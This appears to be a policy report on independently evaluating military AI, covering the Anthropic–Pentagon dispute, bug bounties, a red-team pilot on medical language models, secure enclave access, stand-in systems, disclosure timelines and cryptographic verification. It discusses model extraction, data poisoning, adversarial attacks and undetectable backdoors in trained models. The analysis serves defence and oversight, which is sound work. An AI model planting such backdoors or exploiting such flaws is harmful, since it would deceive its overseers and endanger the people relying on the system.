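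The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national-security purposes, whoever makes them. Lawmakers justified the exclusion by saying that national security is the responsibility of member states and that international law is a better framework for military AI. The Act's rules for high-risk civilian systems include record-keeping, human oversight and measures against data poisoning and adversarial inputs. The Act will therefore require a company selling software that sorts job applicants to guard against such attacks, but not a company selling a military target detector. If a police force later uses that detector, the Act can apply.

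Britain relies on Parliament to question ministers, but ministers control most of the information. In its 2023 report on AI in weapons, *Proceed with Caution*, a House of Lords committee asked the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, but the government declined. The House of Commons Defence Committee can hear evidence and receive private briefings, but it has no practical way to force ministers to hand over secret papers. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sees much more secret material, but it mainly oversees the intelligence agencies, so an Army targeting system could easily fall outside its work.

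### Anthropic as an informal check

With official checks this limited, a supplier may be one of the few outsiders that know a system's weaknesses. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested how far a supplier can use that knowledge. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute in detail.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. The company's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept these two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told officials that the company's training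 and testing had not convinced it that Claude was safe for either purpose.

Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of its model were a weak check because they were purely contractual. Anthropic could have refused to sign a contract, but it could not enforce the limits technically or directly see how the Pentagon used the model, so it might never have discovered a breach.

The Pentagon objected to a company having even that much power. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Defence Secretary Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the Pentagon. A democratic argument for his position is that voters can remove a president but not the head of a private company. A company can also be wrong about what is safe, or change its policy for commercial reasons. War on the Rocks agrees that leaving such decisions to companies causes problems,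 but argues that the Pentagon's weak testing undermines its claim to be the only judge. Nguyen thinks Congress should set the limits.

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to agree. When it refused, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. By 3 March the Pentagon had acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged each action in a different court.

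In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair hearing, and that the designation did not meet the legal definition of a supply-chain risk. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude on national-security systems, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That concession helped Anthropic, but it gives little reassurance about the other models on military networks, whose makers could also have planted hidden behaviour during training.

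The appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September, under a broader law than the one in the California case. According to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*, the California case depended on a definition that requires sabotage or subversion by "an adversary", whereas the definition in the Washington case covers manipulation of a product by "any person". The majority decided training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation. The judges did not doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but said the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

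*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority found enough risk in Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates to uphold the designation. Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, so a defence secretary could apply the same reasoning to other suppliers. The ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of contractors' work for it, but does not ban Claude from the rest of the government.

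Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Even if Anthropic won completely, the Pentagon would not have to accept its limits, since Judge Lin also held that the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier it likes.

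## Can outsiders examine defence AI without helping an enemy?

A supplier such as Anthropic knows a good deal about its own model's weaknesses, but the Pentagon can replace a supplier that objects to how its model is used. Outsiders with no contract to lose are freer to criticise, but they need enough access to a system to find its flaws. Any arrangement that gives them access can be judged by what flaws they could find, what information could leak, who would receive the findings, and who could suppress them.

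| Arrangement | Flaws it can find | What could leak | Who hears first | Who can suppress the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty | Ordinary software flaws, and whatever queries reveal | Anything contestants learn by querying | The owner and the firm running the contest | The owner |
| Cleared panel | Almost any, given enough files and time | Whatever members remember or copy | The agency that sponsors the panel | The same agency |
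| Secure access | Most flaws in the model itself | Descriptions of flaws | The evaluators and the owner | The owner, unless a contract or law prevents it |
| Stand-in system | Flaws in the parts it shares with the secret system | The shared design, and attacks that carry over | Whoever the finder tells | Nobody, but the owner can hide whether a flaw carries over |
| Company auditor | Flaws in a commercial model and its safeguards | Trade secrets | The company's board | The company |

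### Bug bounties

In a bug bounty, an organisation pays people who find and report flaws in its software. The Pentagon ran the US government's first, Hack the Pentagon, from 18 April to 12 May 2016. According to the Department of Defense's *“Hack the Pentagon” Fact Sheet* (2016), the company HackerOne helped recruit 1,410 participants, who attacked five public websites. The first report arrived after 13 minutes. The Pentagon received 1,189 reports and judged 138 valid and unique.

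*Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, an account by the US Digital Service, describes a contest that found 138 flaws, all of which earlier penetration tests had missed. Only about 250 people submitted reports. The contest cost $150,000, or about $1,087 per flaw. The Pentagon estimated that a similar audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million, though it didn't commission one to compare. The Pentagon had a repair team on standby and fixed every flaw.

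The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that a later contest, in 2022, drew 648 reports in seven days, 349 of them "actionable", for $75,000 in bounties and $35,000 in bonuses and awards. HackerOne, which has a commercial interest in such programmes, counted more than 3,000 flaws that the Pentagon had fixed through its whole programme, fewer than 500 of them found in bounty contests. Most of the others presumably came through the Pentagon's standing policy of accepting reports from anyone. A permanent legal channel may therefore find more flaws than short contests, although it also has more time.

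Anyone could already reach the websites in the Hack the Pentagon bug bounty, so inviting people to attack them gave an enemy little. But if 1,410 contestants each submitted 100 pictures to a target detector, they would collect 141,000 pictures labelled by the detector, which someone could use to train a copy of it (model extraction). HackerOne could arrange background checks, but these would not stop an enemy agent with a clean record. A standby team also could not retrain a detector overnight to fix the flaws that contestants found. Bounties are better suited to the ordinary software around a model, such as the server that delivers its updates.

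### The medical pilot

In January 2025 the Pentagon announced that it had crowdsourced tests of AI models. Nextgov's *DOD announces completion of pilot to identify medical AI vulnerabilities* (2025) reports that Humane Intelligence, a technology non-profit, ran the exercise. Participants tested three well-known language models on two tasks, summarising clinical notes and giving medical advice as a chatbot. According to DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* (2025), more than 200 participants produced over 800 findings of possible vulnerabilities and biases. They used fictional patients, so the exercise put no medical records at risk.

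The participants included clinicians and analysts who volunteered from the military health system. Their expertise helped, since a doctor is more likely than a hacker to notice that a summary has left out an allergy. But they worked for the organisation that might adopt the models, so the exercise was only partly external. The Pentagon called the 800 findings "potential" and did not say how many it had confirmed, so they can't be compared directly with the 138 website flaws.

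The Pentagon mentioned demographic bias but gave few other details. When DefenseScoop asked which models it had tested, a spokesperson replied that the study had masked their identities to prevent bias during the evaluation. Masking is good practice during testing because it stops testers from favouring a brand, but it doesn't justify withholding the names afterwards. Without the names, a civilian hospital that uses one of the models can't learn what the testers found about it.

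The Pentagon planned to turn the results into benchmark datasets for judging future products and to write a guide so that other offices could run similar exercises. Cleared analysts could test intelligence summarisers in the same way, by looking for omissions in summaries of invented documents.

### Cleared panels and a reserve of experts

Anyone who tests a model on real drone footage will usually need a security clearance. A standing panel is one way to find independent people who have one. JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists, has advised the US government on secret technical questions since 1960 and has published some of its work, including a 2017 report on AI. Such a panel could in principle find any flaw that the programme's own engineers could. However, the sponsor chooses the questions and receives the answers. In 2019 the Pentagon ended its main contract with JASON, which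 survived because the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons took over as sponsor. There is no evidence that the Pentagon meant to silence the group, but a sponsor that wanted to silence a panel could do so by ending its contract.

The Institute for Law & AI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025) proposes a larger pool called the National AI Reserve Corps, with members from companies, universities and non-profits. The government would give members security clearances in advance, train them together perhaps twice a year, and call them up in a crisis. They could serve for up to 130 days a year under slightly looser conflict-of-interest rules than those for ordinary officials. Preparation is essential because even the faster hiring routes take three to six months, and the highest clearances can take more than a year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *America's military is racing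 to integrate AI. Does it have the talent?* reports that a recent presidential memorandum orders the creation of a similar body, the AI National Security Strategic Reserve.

Both plans are meant for emergencies, but members could also test systems between crises. If 200 people each gave ten days a year, the reserve would have 2,000 working days. That would be enough for 40 evaluations a year if each took five people ten days. The Pentagon's eight authorised suppliers could create a need for 320 a year, eight times as many.

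Many of the best candidates for the reserve would face obstacles. A large share of AI experts in the United States are not citizens and can't get the necessary clearances. Others own shares in AI companies and could profit from a bad report on a competitor. As a compromise, company employees could design the attacks and people with no stake in any supplier could score the results. Congress could make the findings harder to suppress by requiring the reserve to send them to the congressional defence committees and the sponsoring agency at the same time.

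### Secure access

Secure access lets evaluators work on a model inside an environment that its owner controls, so they can't easily take the model away. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out how this could work. Hurel and her colleagues wrote it for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, with Google's support, and consulted 39 experts. The framework covers closed general-purpose models but not models with niche uses, so applying it to a drone's target recogniser is an extrapolation.

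Hurel and colleagues rate the risks of each type of access. The table gives some of their ratings, which they call indicative. A dash means they gave no rating.

| What evaluators may do | Theft of the model | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query it | Medium | – | Low |
| Read its parameters | High | – | High |
| Change its parameters | Medium | High | Medium |
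| See test data and results | – | Low | High |

Overall, they place test data and results among the least risky types of access. That may be right for a commercial chatbot, but a target detector's test results list the conditions in which it fails, so a defence version of the table should rate them as riskier.

Hurel and colleagues suggest reducing the risks by screening evaluators, logging their sessions, ending their access automatically, and using environments from which nobody can export files. They also suggest enclaves, which are protected parts of a processor that keep their memory encrypted so even the computer's administrator can't read it. The owner sends in the encrypted parameter file, and the evaluators send in their attack software. The processor signs a statement of which programs it has loaded, so each side can check that the other has not swapped anything. The attack software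 can compute gradients from the real parameters, as in any white-box attack, but the evaluators see only the results the owner has agreed to release, such as the model's accuracy under attack.

Suppose a detector has 50 million parameters of two bytes each, or 100 million bytes in total, and the enclave releases at most 1,000 bytes a day. Copying the parameters would take 100,000 days, or about 274 years. But a description of a flaw, such as "misses trucks under nets at dawn", takes only 32 bytes. The limit protects the parameters far better than knowledge of the flaw, so the evaluators would still need clearances.

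Giving evaluators their own copy is riskier. Hurel and colleagues cite LLaMA, a language model that Meta sent to approved researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its parameters, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Researchers have also repeatedly extracted secrets from enclaves, often with physical control of the machine, so a classified model should run in a guarded building even if it is in an enclave. Evaluators who can't examine the parameters directly also have to decide in advance what their software should look for, which makes unexpected flaws harder to find.

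The contract determines whether the owner can suppress the results. Hurel and colleagues recommend disclosure agreements and legal protection for good-faith research. RUSI adds in its summary that security concerns should not impede safety-critical evaluation, but no outside evaluator can make a defence ministry follow this advice.

### Stand-in systems

A programme's engineers could also build a stand-in with the same design as the secret system, train it on public pictures and release it. Suitable pictures exist, such as those TNO gathered for its poisoning experiment. Anyone could then attack the stand-in and publish what they found.

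Whether a flaw carries over depends on its cause. Suppose the secret detector and the stand-in both began as the same open-weight model, shrink each video frame to the same size, and ignore any object that appears in only one frame. A weakness in any of these features will probably affect both systems, but one that comes from the secret training pictures, such as a lack of snow scenes or a backdoor, will probably be missing from the stand-in. The stand-in will also have flaws that the real detector lacks.

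In RAND's experiment with tiny pictures, attackers who knew the classifier's design reduced its accuracy to 15 per cent, compared with 18 per cent for attackers who didn't. If military detectors behaved similarly, publishing the design would help an enemy only a little, but a stand-in with the same design would also resemble the real detector only slightly more than any other model would. Building the stand-in on the same open-weight base as the detector should make it more faithful, but would also reveal to the enemy which model to practise on.

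Cleared testers could measure how well the stand-in represents the secret detector by checking how many of the outsiders' published attacks on the stand-in also work on the detector. If 12 out of 40 do, the programme can announce a carry-over rate of 30 per cent without saying which 12. An enemy with a captured drone could identify them by trying all 40, so cleared testers should attack the stand-in first and repair what they can before releasing it. A low carry-over rate would not show that the detector was safe, because the outsiders never had access to its secret parts. It could also mean that the programme had chosen a poor stand-in, so someone independent should check the choice.

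### Staged disclosure

Whoever finds a flaw then has to decide whom to tell. Software researchers usually tell the maker first and hold back the details until a fix is available or a deadline passes. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives makers 90 days, which puts pressure on slow ones. If the maker fixes the flaw in time, the team waits another 30 days before publishing the details so that users can install the fix.

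A defence version could keep the stages but change the audiences. The finder would tell the programme office on the first day. Within about a week, operators, the Pentagon's test office and the congressional defence committees would get a summary of the danger and the precautions to take, but not how to reproduce the flaw. The details would stay restricted until every fielded copy was repaired. If the deadline passed first, the details would go to cleared overseers outside the programme, so the programme could not suppress the report.

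The public could get a shorter summary, though even a vague one might prompt an enemy to look for the flaw. An annual count of serious flaws found and repaired would give an enemy very little information, and the public could still see whether repairs were keeping up.

*New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026), a notice from the law firm Wiley, describes a House subcommittee's proposal for a Pentagon programme to report, track, analyse and repair AI incidents and vulnerabilities. The proposal, intended for the fiscal year 2027 defence act, provides for protected disclosures, but other details were still vague when the subcommittee released it in May 2026.

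Someone also has to decide whether details are still dangerous to release. In *Balancing Act*, written for Transparency International's defence programme, Wegener (2025) accepts that information about the vulnerabilities of critical infrastructure can be a legitimate secret. She recommends a public-interest test, in which officials weigh the harm of disclosure against its benefits, and independent review of their decision. Her organisation found such tests in the laws of only two of the five countries it examined in a 2024 report.

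### When no repair exists

A publication deadline is useful only if it leads to a repair. If no repair is possible, the deadline should instead force a decision about how the armed forces use the system.

A senior official outside the programme could withdraw the detector, restrict it, or accept the risk in writing. A restriction might require confirmation from a second sensor before any strike. Operators need to know about the weakness as long as they use the detector, and so do allies with the same model. The details could stay secret, but the decision should expire after perhaps six months, so that someone has to check again whether a repair is available. If the enemy has started using the flaw by then, there is much less reason for secrecy, and publication may bring in researchers who can help.

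### Embedded evaluators and company auditors

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* to commit the company to embedding outside evaluators, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would match this, according to the news agency ANI.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Each company promised to hire an independent auditor or evaluator to check whether its safeguards work. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the auditor answers to a committee of the company's board, which must make sure the company fixes any problems. The accord doesn't create a common government-appointed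 auditor or specify a testing method, though the companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

The company therefore learns the result first and can probably keep it from everyone else. President Trump described the approach as "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

No company or official appears to have said that either arrangement covers classified military use. An evaluator working inside Anthropic also could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude on its networks, because Anthropic itself could not. The evaluator might find flaws that the military version inherits from the ordinary model, such as a backdoor from the first stage of training, but would miss any that came from the Pentagon's own instructions, documents or connected tools.

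RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* distinguishes government access from access for independent evaluators. The Pentagon can examine the models it buys, at least by querying them, but this doesn't give independent evaluators access. The Pentagon could extend the companies' arrangements with embedded evaluators by inviting those with clearances to repeat their tests on the classified version.

### Sharing incidents with allies

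Two allies may each see one strange failure and dismiss it, but recognise an attack once they compare reports. This is most likely when they have trained models on the same data. If someone poisoned the battlefield images that Ukraine shares, for example, detectors in several countries could fail in the same way. To find out, the allies could share the picture that caused the error, the wrong label and the version of the training data, without having to exchange whole models. American, British and Australian forces went further and exchanged AI models during a trial in Britain in 2023.

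Any ally that hears about a flaw could leak it. If each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so, telling the 31 other members of NATO carries a 27 per cent chance of at least one leak (1 − 0.99³¹), compared with 4 per cent for telling four close partners. It therefore makes sense to give the details only to allies that use the affected model or data, and to warn the others in general terms. Intelligence services usually require a recipient to ask before passing information on, so the country that found the flaw could stop the details from spreading further.

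### Verification between rivals

Rival states might also want to check each other's AI, for example to verify an agreement not to let it launch certain weapons. Arms control has usually relied on things that inspectors can count or measure. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* gives an example from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25. The two had an identical first stage, so inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons they emitted. This worked because an SS-20 carried three warheads and an SS-25 only one.

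Inspectors cannot tell from the outside what an AI model will do. A drone that attacks only armoured vehicles can look the same as one that attacks anything warm, and their parameter files may be the same size. Even with both files, inspectors could not reliably predict from the parameters what each drone would do. The owner could also load a different file after the inspection.

Help Net Security suggests starting with computing power, whose use inspectors could measure and track much as they track nuclear material. This might work for the largest models, which need enormous data centres. It would miss many of the models that steer cheap drones, because an engineer can train a small detection model on a desktop computer. The political prospects for such inspections are also poor. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian strategic warheads, expired in February 2026, and the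 Biological Weapons Convention still has no working verification system after decades in force.

### Cryptographic proofs

Cryptography can help with a narrower task, which is to prove a fact about a secret model without revealing its parameters. The owner first publishes a commitment:

c = H(θ, r)

Here θ is the model's parameters, r is a random number, and H is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. Nobody can feasibly work out the parameters from c, and the owner can't feasibly find other parameters that give the same c. An inspector then sends a picture x. The owner returns a label y with a zero-knowledge proof, which is a mathematical certificate that the owner knows values of θ and r for which

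H(θ, r) = c and f(x; θ) = y

The inspector can check the certificate but learns nothing about the parameters beyond what the label reveals. If the inspector chooses 300 random pictures after the owner publishes the commitment, and receives 300 correct labels with valid proofs, the result is as strong as evidence from 300 error-free trials in the inspector's own laboratory.

Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, which limits the method's use on large models. Like any test on sample pictures, the proofs can also miss a backdoor. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues showed that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant a backdoor that nobody can feasibly detect by querying it.

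A valid proof also doesn't show that the drone carries the committed model. To show that, the drone's processor would have to sign a statement of which file it had loaded, and a rival would have to trust a processor made by its opponent. The method is more promising between allies, or between an army and its supplier, when one side wants to check a test result and the other wants to keep the model secret.

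### One flaw, two routes

Suppose the makers of a small attack drone adapted its target recogniser from an open-weight model. The recogniser misses howitzers under blue tarpaulins because the open model learned from public photographs in which blue tarpaulins nearly always covered market stalls, and the adapted version kept that association. Engineers need 60 days to retrain the recogniser and another 60 to update every drone.

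The table shows what happens to the flaw under two arrangements. In one, cleared evaluators have secure access to the real recogniser. In the other, a university team works on a public stand-in based on the same open model as the recogniser.

| Day | Secure access | Stand-in |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The evaluators tell the programme office | The university team tells the programme office |
| 5 | Operators receive a warning | Cleared testers confirm that the real recogniser has the flaw |
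| 7 | The test office and congressional committees receive a summary | Operators, the test office and the committees receive the same information |
| 60 | Engineers finish the repair | Engineers finish the repair |
| 90 | The public knows nothing | The university team publishes its paper |
| 120 | The last drone gets the update | The last drone gets the update |
| Year's end | The public sees one more flaw in the annual count | The public knows about the flaw, but not that the drone had it |

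With secure access, the enemy learns about the flaw only through a leak or by noticing that drones ignore guns under blue tarpaulins, but the public has to trust the annual count. With the stand-in, the enemy can read the paper on day 90, when about half the drones still have the old model, and it could have found the flaw earlier by attacking the stand-in. But the programme can't suppress the paper, and other users of the open model can repair their own versions.

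The programme could ask the university team to wait until day 120, but a special request would reveal that the real drone probably has the flaw. The programme could avoid this by asking for a 120-day wait on every report, whether or not the real drone has the flaw.

If the engineers had no fix, the cleared evaluators' report would go to an official who could restrict the drone's use while the details stayed secret. The university team would still be free to publish on day 120. To persuade the team to wait longer, the programme would probably have to get security clearances for some members and tell them the reason for the delay, and the team could still refuse.
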